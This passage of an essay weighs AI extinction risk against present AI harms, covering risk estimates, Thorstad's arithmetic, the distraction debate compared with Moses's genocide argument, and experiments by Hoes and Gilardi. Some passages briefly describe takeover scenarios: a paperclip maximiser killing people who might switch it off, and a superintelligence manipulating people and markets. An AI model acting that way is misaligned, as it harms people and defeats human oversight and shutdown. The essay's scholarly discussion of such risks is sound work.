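Estimates of *p* vary widely. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, against 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he said that none of these figures had changed much. He thought that competition between companies had raised the risk from AI, that better governance had lowered it, and that the switch to language models had raised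 it in some ways and lowered it in others.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a much more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). His statement can't go straight into the formula, because "high" is not a percentage and people might survive a takeover.

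AI researchers gave a lower answer in a 2023 survey. The 1,321 who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. AI has advanced so much in the three years since the survey that the same researchers might answer differently today.

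A more recent survey has the opposite weakness. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 nearly the same question. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. They had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, and the question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

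Kestin and Soares also asked the audience whether they agreed with the 2023 statement. Before the talk, 93% did. They compare this with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Because the statement uses the word "alongside", none of these figures measures how many people would put extinction ahead of ordinary AI harms.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides often use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" without distinguishing them. Other disagreement is unavoidable because past frequencies are little help in estimating the risk. *Extinction of the human species* points out that anything able to kill everyone would have to be either historically very rare or entirely new.

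Still, going from 5% to 70% changes the expected number of lives saved by a factor of 14, while moving from one column of the table to the other changes it by a factor of 100. Someone who accepts the researchers' median but believes safety work is effective has more reason to pay for it than someone who accepts the Harvard figure but thinks the work is useless. If Christiano is right about the next three years, the work is more urgent, but a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late.

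### Where the next dollar should go

Even if extinction is the worst outcome, it doesn't follow that the next dollar or hour should go to preventing it. The value of that dollar or hour also depends on how much others already spend on prevention and whether useful work remains to be done.

Ord estimates that nuclear war is a hundred times less likely than AI to end humanity's prospects. But he also reports that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew, and that experts had to leave the field. A grant that keeps one of the few remaining arms-control specialists employed might do more than the same grant to an AI safety institute with a hundred staff. That would depend on what the specialist could achieve, which we can't infer from how bad or how likely nuclear war is.

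Neglect also changes over time, so an argument from neglect made in 2020 needs new figures in 2026. Ord was writing before ChatGPT when he called existential risks more neglected than present suffering. In February 2024 he reported that 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at a British summit focused on existential risk from AI, and that the United States and Britain had each founded an AI safety institute. Funders and researchers tend to take up the most promising work first, so additional money achieves less as a field grows.

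The same reasoning can favour a much smaller harm. Suppose a parliament could stop most sexual deepfakes by adding one clause to an existing law. An hour spent drafting that clause might well do more good than the thousandth hour of debate about extinction, even if every member agrees that extinction would be incomparably worse.

### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that it is good to create happy people and that we should maximise expected value. He then shows that believing the risk is high can weaken the case for reducing it.

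Suppose each century of human life has the value *v*, and the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to have 1/*r* centuries, counting this one, so survival is worth *v*/*r*. Work that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. The value of that work is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would probably go extinct within a few centuries even if it survived this one. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth one more century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than Bostrom's figures imply.

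Bostrom's defenders can avoid this result if risk is high now but will fall once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century would be worth 1,000 centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth 20 centuries, instead of a tenth of one. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. For AI, it depends largely on whether advanced systems would help people control other dangers or keep producing new ones.

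His later paper objects that Bostrom's "millionth of one percentage point" is larger than it sounds, because it is a reduction in the risk over a billion years. To have even that small a chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to bring its extinction risk below about two in a million per century.

Thorstad also reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. On the most favourable of three models, the original estimate was between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and counts only what the programme does in the present century. This raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 1%, the cost is between $13 and $50, which is lower than the charities' cost. On the other two models, the programme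 costs more per year of life saved than the charities at either level of risk.

These corrections reduce the estimated value of future generations but don't affect the table of present lives, which counts only the eight billion people alive today. Someone persuaded by Thorstad could still rank AI extinction first, but they would need a better estimate of *f* than Bostrom needed.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* defends the original case and cites an estimate that 10<sup>52</sup> people could live in the future. With a population that large, even a slight chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true keeps the expected value enormous. But the case then depends on a very small probability of a very large gain, and many people distrust such bets.

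### Very small probabilities

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an immense reward tomorrow. You are almost sure he is lying, but if he promises enough, the reward multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest is still more than your wallet is worth, so maximizing expected value means handing it over.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) answers that the chances people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in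 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could kill eight billion people.

This is a good reason to take the catastrophe seriously, but the chance that a particular gift prevents it may still be tiny. Suppose a $10,000 donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction. Its expected benefit is eight lives, compared with two if the money were spent on bed nets. Many reasonable people would choose the bed nets. The objection is weaker for a government, which can fund thousands of such projects, so that their combined chance of success is no longer tiny.

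We can also use Price's rule to decide when a risk is worth attention, but not which risk deserves the most. Price asks why we should not care about both long-term and short-term risks from AI.

### Whose values?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the values built into the field. They trace its main approach to three beliefs: that people should use technology to go beyond their present biology, that more total happiness is always better, and that the far future should dominate our choices. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. Yet Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on such beliefs. Under it, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as extinction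 would.

Cremer and Kemp also object to how strict priority treats disasters that fall just short of existential. Many definitions of a global catastrophe start at the loss of about a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people today. If civilisation later recovered, Bostrom's approach would give such a disaster comparatively little weight. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody understands societies well enough to predict which catastrophes humanity would recover from. They suspect that researchers favour AI over climate change partly because less evidence constrains what researchers imagine about AI. Ord is more flexible than Bostrom, since he would devote some resources to lesser catastrophes that make an existential one more likely.

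The objection is stronger against the wide definition of existential risk than against concern about extinction. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. The calculation about eight billion living people assumes only that it is better to save more lives, and none of the three beliefs.

Forethought, a research group that shares the concern for the far future, rejects Maxipok for another reason. A strong world government might, for example, remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make civilisation 5% worse by restricting freedom and diversity. If a future without that government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, its expected value is 99, compared with a certain 95 under the government. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding catastrophe counts.

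### What people owe to those harmed now

An expected-value calculation treats lives as interchangeable, but some moral claims depend on who wronged whom. One possible objection Thorstad lists is that duties to repair past wrongs come before duties to improve the far future. If a government's software wrongly stops a family's benefits, the government owes that family the money, even if spending it on AI safety research would save more lives. Jecker (2024) makes a related claim about fairness, arguing that attention to existential risk diverts concern from how societies distribute AI's benefits and dangers.

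Ord's remark about the powerlessness of future people is a partial answer. They can't sue or vote, which is a reason to protect them, but it doesn't cancel a debt to someone already harmed. The two duties also often fall on different people. The government has to repay the family, while a donor who had no part in the wrong is freer to choose between safety research and legal aid.

An article in Time compares the choice to climate policy, which has to deal with air pollution and present disasters while preventing worse ones later. It accepts that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, but argues that the two have common causes and much room for cooperation. Requiring companies to test their systems before release, for example, could catch both a biased hiring tool and a model able to help design a pathogen. The tests would differ, though, and an understaffed regulator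 would still have to decide which to run first.

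## The claim that extinction warnings distract from present AI harms, compared with Moses's argument

Critics who make the distraction claim argue that warnings about extinction by AI leave people less protected against ordinary AI harms, because the warnings take attention that would otherwise have gone to those harms. This goes further than saying that extinction is very unlikely, since someone could believe that and still see no harm in the warnings.

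The complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms became common in 2023, after two open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. In June the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues summarise its two main objections. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

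### The premises of the distraction claim

Swoboda and colleagues restate the complaint as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to draft laws about AI that does not exist yet. Another premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

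For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, not only AI, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that frightened the public to escape regulation would be taking a risk, because frightened people tend to want more regulation. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

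This reconstruction focuses mostly on who gains from extinction talk, and less on the simpler idea that time and money are limited. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, starts from that idea. The researchers point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics cannot study every danger at once. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public attention clusters on the same dangers. Their example is an asteroid strike, which could end humanity but gets little money because societies have chosen to spend it on more likely problems.

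Put this way, the distraction claim has four premises:

1. Lawmakers, researchers, funders and the public have limited attention for AI's dangers.
2. Extinction warnings take up a substantial part of that attention.
3. Without the warnings, much of that part would have gone to ordinary AI harms.
4. It would have done more good there.

Few people would deny the first premise, and researchers can test the second by counting articles or grants. The third is a claim about what would have happened without the warnings, the quantity *C* in the newspaper example, but its supporters often defend it with evidence that bears only on the second. For instance, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. That figure does not show that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the money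 on present AI harms.

Richards and colleagues argue more specifically that a focus on extinction could lead to badly designed rules. Limits on the open release of AI models might make sense as protection against a system that escapes control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies gain a monopoly. Researchers who had to fill in a questionnaire about how their work affects existential risk might give less thought to whether it reinforces social biases. Both effects are plausible, but Richards and colleagues give no example of either.

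The fourth premise depends on how likely extinction is. A fire alarm distracts an audience from a lecture, but the distraction is justified if the building is on fire. Richards and colleagues think a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely to kill everyone, and they expect clear warning signs first, such as an economy that runs without human labour. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such signs would come in time, since a superintelligence might get what it needed by trading on financial markets and manipulating people.

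Richards and colleagues also claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". If attention is limited, though, work on known harms also takes attention from existential risk, since a regulator who spends the year on deepfakes has not spent it on engineered pathogens. This asymmetry holds only if work on present harms also protects against extinction, as Richards and colleagues hope. In that case the two kinds of work overlap, and some work on extinction should help with present harms too. They partly concede this, because they expect research on detecting manipulation by AI systems to bring immediate benefits.

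Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that extinction warnings draw attention away from more than present AI harms. They begin with a Buddhist tale in which a hare, struck by a falling fruit, decides that the world is ending and starts a stampede that almost carries the other animals into the sea. They say that extinction by AI gets more weight than it should because it makes headlines. In their view, the subjects that lose attention include ordinary AI harms, the great benefits AI might bring, such as new antibiotics, and other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections.

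Jecker and colleagues argue that this diversion happens but do not measure it. They cite a survey in which most of 1,600 scientists worried about problems such as entrenched bias and easier fraud, but the survey was about AI tools in science, so it is weak evidence of how the same people would rank extinction. Their stronger evidence concerns William MacAskill, a leading defender of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They report that he accepts that longtermism favours moving resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. On his account the diversion is deliberate, but it is diversion from poverty relief and is no evidence about funding for work on biased algorithms.

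BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a post on a medical ethics blog, describes a different mechanism. It argues that misinformation and loss of privacy seem trivial next to annihilation. This could happen even if attention were not scarce, since a reader might follow every story about deepfakes and still decide that they hardly matter compared with the end of the world. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), which describes how the two camps in AI research see each other, reports that people worried about loss of control compare working only on algorithmic harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. If lawmakers thought the same way, there would be a threshold effect even if the lesser harms got plenty of coverage.

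### Can worry about one AI harm raise worry about others?

Price and Connelly (2023) reply to the Nature editorial in *Nature and the Machines* that it is absurd to assume we can't worry about two things at once. A person can, but it is harder for a parliament to deal with both because its time is limited. Their better point is that the risks are connected. If addictive apps damage people's mental health, a society will find it harder to cope with any other threat. Some near-term dangers, such as AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction, become visible only to those watching the newest systems.

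Price and Connelly also compare two kinds of error. Emergency departments test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home someone with a dangerous heart condition, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price and Connelly want extinction warnings handled like chest pain. A critic could answer that unnecessary tests keep nurses from other patients.

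The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, observes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that if total attention to AI's dangers is fixed, any extra attention to extinction must be taken from other harms. If the warnings make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, the total grows, and other harms may receive some of the increase. Suppose a warning leads a parliament to debate extinction for 20 more hours. If it spends 30 more hours on AI's dangers altogether, ordinary harms get 10 more hours. If it spends only 12 more, they get 8 fewer.

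Whether extinction warnings reduce or increase attention to present AI harms is an empirical question. Häggström mentions two preliminary studies that suggest an increase, including Grunewald's figures on attention after the 2023 letters, but calls neither conclusive. Hoes and Gilardi have since tested this experimentally.

Häggström had expected each camp to accuse the other of distraction, but found that the complaints come overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. Among those who warn about extinction, Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has called the replacement of humans by AI a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that people need to confront those "urgently". This counts against the suspicion that people who fear extinction want others to stop talking about present harms. However, the imbalance in complaints may only mean that the camp that gets more attention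 has less reason to complain.

If extinction warnings draw attention away from ordinary harms, those harms should get more attention when the warnings fade. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and supports the shift because resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. But a government that loses interest in extinction may not turn to discrimination or fraud. It may instead join the accelerationists, a third camp that Häggström describes, and concentrate on building AI faster.

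### What the distraction claim shares with Moses's argument

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Moses's argument with the distraction claim, so the parallel has neither defenders nor critics yet.

Both arguments treat attention as scarce, but Moses relies on this less. He is mainly concerned that people fail to recognize how serious a massacre is when it does not resemble the Holocaust, and so are less shocked than they should be. This is closer to the concern that present AI harms seem minor compared with annihilation than to Richards and colleagues' worry that issues compete for limited time.

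The AI debate also has a model case, the sudden takeover by a single superintelligent machine. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI told to make as many paperclips as it can, which kills people because they might switch it off or because it can use the material in their bodies. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that such examples have led people to overlook slower routes to catastrophe. Moses makes the same complaint about using the Holocaust as the model for genocide. Unlike the Holocaust, which no honest person can dismiss, the paperclip maximiser is invented, so it is a weaker model in that a sceptic can dismiss it as science fiction.

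Both arguments also include the claim that the ranking serves the powerful. Moses says that states wrote the Genocide Convention to exclude their own conduct, and he can cite the negotiations as evidence. The evidence that extinction warnings serve AI companies is weaker. Philosophers developed the idea of existential risk before today's AI companies adopted it. A company that repeats the warning is also warning about its own product, whereas the states that condemned genocide were mostly condemning others. A company could still benefit if the warnings led to laws that covered future systems but not the products it sells today.

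Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when AI companies lead debates about ethics. That concern is fair, but it does not show what effect the warnings have had, and people on both sides have interests. The Noema essay's four writers include a Google vice president, and one of the seven people who found the distraction claim largely unsupported works for the Future of Life Institute.

### Where the comparison breaks down

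Genocide is a legal finding about acts that people have committed. When a court decides that a massacre was not genocide, the victims have already been killed, but the recognition, punishment or help that should follow is still undecided. No court will ever make a finding of extinction, so the closest equivalent to a "not genocide" verdict is a judgement that some danger is not existential. The philosopher Émile Torres's essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) opens with such a judgement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had told an interviewer that climate change is "not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". Tallinn was classifying climate change and did not say that anyone may ignore it. Moses's question about killings that fall short of genocide also applies here, namely whether people who hear that a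 harm is outside the worst category conclude that they may ignore it.

Moses can also argue that the ranking is wrong even if it diverts no attention, because the deaths he considers neglected can equal or exceed those in recognised genocides. The AI critics cannot make the same argument, since extinction would kill everyone. They have to show instead that extinction is too unlikely to deserve its rank or that the warnings do damage.

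Preventing extinction would also protect the people who suffer the lesser harms. A woman who lost her benefits because of a faulty algorithm would die in an extinction along with everyone else, whereas stopping a genocide in one country does little for civilians under bombardment in another. But lowering the risk of extinction does not restore her benefits, and she is worse off if the money for it came from the office that would have corrected the mistake. Bristow and colleagues report a more hostile version of this complaint, that AI will probably not hurt elites until it has hurt everybody else. On that view, rich people are drawn to worrying about extinction because it is the one AI harm that could reach them.

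Moses believes that the pursuit of permanent security leads to genocide, war crimes and lawful bombing alike, and he takes this as a reason to stop ranking them. In the AI debate, by contrast, people who take extinction seriously use common causes to answer their critics. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction, and Bristow and colleagues find that both camps blame competitive pressure and weak accountability. If they are right, ranking extinction above present harms makes little difference to some policies, such as holding companies responsible for what their systems do.

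### Permanent security and existential security

A state that seeks permanent security tries to remove threats before they appear, and people who want to prevent extinction by AI also act against something that does not exist yet. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls their goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) uses the same term for a security policy centred on the survival of humankind.

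The resemblance is closest to the liberal kind of permanent security, whose supporters also claim to make the world safe for humanity. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Neither search for safety has an obvious stopping point. Thorstad calculates that the risk of extinction would have to be very low for humanity to last a billion years, so someone who counts all future generations has a reason to keep reducing it.

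Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even the worst disasters of the past, including the world wars, were mere ripples from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres makes the harshest charge against longtermists in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, which says that they "trivialize past atrocities", including the Holocaust, and give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise similar atrocities in future. Torres comes closer to Moses than anyone else in the AI debate, because the charge is about excusing mass killing as well as neglecting harm.

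The worry has some basis. Jecker and colleagues warn that people could use the prospect of extinction to justify sacrificing the rights of those alive now. Richards and colleagues ask, as a challenge, why anyone who believes in the risk would not bomb data centres in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, had come close to proposing this in Time a few months earlier. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a data centre by air strike if it broke an international ban. Such a strike could kill people who had attacked nobody and could start a war.

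*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they do not apply in the same way to newer work, above all Ord's. Sears proposes means of protection that include mutual restraint and resilience, which make people safer without attacking anyone. Guarding against a future danger is often prudent, as with vaccines and flood barriers. Ohlendorf's reasoning was murderous because he treated a people as the threat, so that killing their children counted as protection. In the AI case the feared thing is a machine, though that could change if a government came to regard a rival nation, or everyone who works on AI, as a danger to humanity. So far, no policy against extinction by AI has led to the armed conflict and mass civilian death that Moses proposes as the signs of permanent security.

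### Ordinary harms that add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh calls the sudden takeover a decisive risk and contrasts it with an accumulative one. A decisive catastrophe has one source, a superintelligence whose influence reaches every important system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each damage a part of the economy, politics or security, and damage in one part makes the others more fragile, until some event sets off a collapse from which societies cannot recover. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction to argue that debates about AI safety consider too few ways an existential threat could arise.

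Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals hack household devices. Each problem is survivable on its own. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer trust any news source turn on one another, governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

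Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be. Kasirzadeh sees no reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but she gives no probability for either and calls for computer simulations.

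Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had made the more modest proposal that AI's ordinary harms could be what Ord calls risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. A war between great powers is one example. An AI arms race could be another, because rivals might neglect safety and stop cooperating on other dangers. This proposal is easier to accept because it does not require the ordinary harms to end civilisation by themselves.

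If either account is right, researchers who study discrimination and those who study extinction have less reason to treat their subjects as separate. Kasirzadeh wants the way social harms compound to get as much attention as the failures of a superintelligence. She proposes that a network of bodies watch for damage building up in each sector, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, and that a central authority oversee the most advanced AI.

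In the accumulative account, extinction and irreversible collapse still rank highest, and an ordinary harm moves up the list only because it might contribute to them. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. When boys at a school make a sexual deepfake of a classmate, they do her serious harm. That harm would count for much less in this account than mass surveillance, and if it counted at all, it would be as a tiny part of a general loss of trust.

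Moses describes a similar pressure on victims' advocates, who present an atrocity as genocide because crimes given lesser names get less help. If funders reserved their money for existential risks, people who study biased hiring software would have a reason to describe it as a step towards collapse. Some of them would get grants, but harms that could not be described that way would still go unfunded.

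Forethought makes the top category less exclusive in a different way, arguing that events short of an existential catastrophe can have effects that last for astronomical lengths of time. Importance then becomes a matter of degree, but it still depends on effects on the distant future. Someone who wanted to help the girl in the deepfake would need a different reason, such as what the picture did to her. Kasirzadeh's account allows for that reason but does not provide it.

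## Experiments and surveys on whether a worst-case label lowers concern for other harms

People argued for about two years over whether extinction warnings distract from present AI harms before anyone published a large experiment on the question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three such experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Each had a control group, which Moses's historical cases lack.

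### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not later claim to have predicted whatever they found.

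In each study, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The headlines were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, and they later suspected that it mixed up a harm's probability with its severity. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures. Someone who thinks deepfakes are certain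 to spread but will do little damage would give them a high likelihood score and a low impact score. The impact question comes closest to testing the worry that present harms seem trivial next to annihilation.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The headlines' effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent.

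| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | *p* | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
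| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The *p* column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, but that threshold is too lenient when they test many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69, including 27 for Study 2. If all 27 were false and the tests were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one came out below 0.05.

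The last column corrects for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each *p* by that number, so with 27 tests a value of 0.002 becomes 0.054. The article does not name its method. After the correction, the only significant change in the table is the rise in Study 1, which is the opposite of what distraction would cause.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for the distraction claim in these experiments. Its *p*-value is only 0.001 above the 0.05 threshold for significance, and since that threshold is a convention, missing it so narrowly is little reason to ignore the result. Study 3 is a better reason for doubt, because more people answered the same question and concern rose slightly. Judging from the reported *p*, the true effect in Study 3 is probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. That range excludes a fall of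 0.42 but easily includes one of 0.1, so the experiments are evidence against a large drop in concern but don't rule out a slight one.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, a more cautious conclusion than the one in the article's title.

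Another result makes the experiments a weaker test than they appear. Participants in Study 3 thought existential harm much less likely than present harms, but rated the impact of the two about the same. At least on that scale, they did not treat extinction as far worse than harms such as biased software. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about people who do, such as a donor who accepts Bostrom's argument.

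Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that lasted about an hour and made a much fuller case than five headlines could. Of those who had known only a little about the subject, 60% left with a higher estimate of the risk. But the survey had no control group and did not ask about ordinary AI harms, so it can't show whether people who became more afraid of extinction became less concerned about deepfakes.

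Hoes and Gilardi's comparison with a group that read nothing also misses one way distraction could happen. When an editor runs an extinction story instead of one about deepfakes, readers' views change partly because they don't see the deepfake story. Measuring that effect would require comparing readers of extinction headlines with readers of headlines about present harms.

Ratings also measure how concerned people are about a harm, not what share of their concern it gets. A participant could keep rating job losses eight out of ten while moving them from first place to third. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank harms, and they also asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, about support for AI policies. Those answers would be better evidence of priorities and action, but the article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

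### Which AI harms worry people most

Participants in all of Hoes and Gilardi's groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, were most concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that of the AI messages they tested on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them.

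Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, wanted to find messages that would move the public to act. They suggest that extinction warnings have not done so because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to imagine how the threat would affect them personally. A parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot but has no similarly concrete picture of harm from a superintelligence.

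If that is right, extinction accounts for only a small part of the public's concern about AI and cannot have drawn much concern away from other harms. The same may not be true of ministers, editors and foundation staff, who hear the argument for existential risk more often and at greater length than most voters.

### How a grave crime changes the judgment of a lesser one

The fall in Study 2 resembles a contrast effect, in which something moderate seems smaller after something extreme. For example, a passenger who gets off a stuffy bus may find a warm day cool (Brewer and Chapman, 2003, *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*). If moral judgments work the same way, regularly thinking about genocide or extinction could make other harms seem mild, even to someone who pays plenty of attention to the other harms.

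People do seem to judge a wrong more leniently when they see it alongside worse ones. *Punishing on a Curve* (Leibovitch 2017), a study of how judges sentence, describes a 1960s experiment in which the psychologist Allen Parducci asked two groups of students to judge 18 bad acts each. Six acts were on both lists. The rest were minor wrongs on one list, such as cheating at solitaire, and grave ones on the other, such as using guns on striking workers. Parducci told the students to judge each act as if it were the only one, but those with the graver list still judged the six shared acts more leniently.

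Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, found a similar effect on punishment. They asked 152 students in Spain to sentence five offenders, the last for a violent robbery. Half the students first sentenced people for more serious crimes, including negligent homicide, and the other half for milder ones, such as threatening behaviour. Those who began with the more serious crimes more often chose 12 or 16 months for the robbery and less often chose 32 or 36. Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that a crime might also seem less serious when reported in a newspaper full of worse ones.

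Other experiments have found no such effect. In *Effect of the Severity of Crime, Attractiveness of the Defendant*, Johnson (1977) gave 128 women students two cases each. Some got a murder and an assault, and others got two similar crimes. Johnson had expected an assault to seem less serious after a murder, but it did not.

Brewer and Chapman's own experiment suggests why the effect appears in some studies and not others. They asked 291 students to rate a series of health hazards and found a contrast after eight extreme hazards but not after two. The contrast was small, appeared only when students rated the extreme and moderate hazards on the same scale, and had disappeared by the second moderate hazard.

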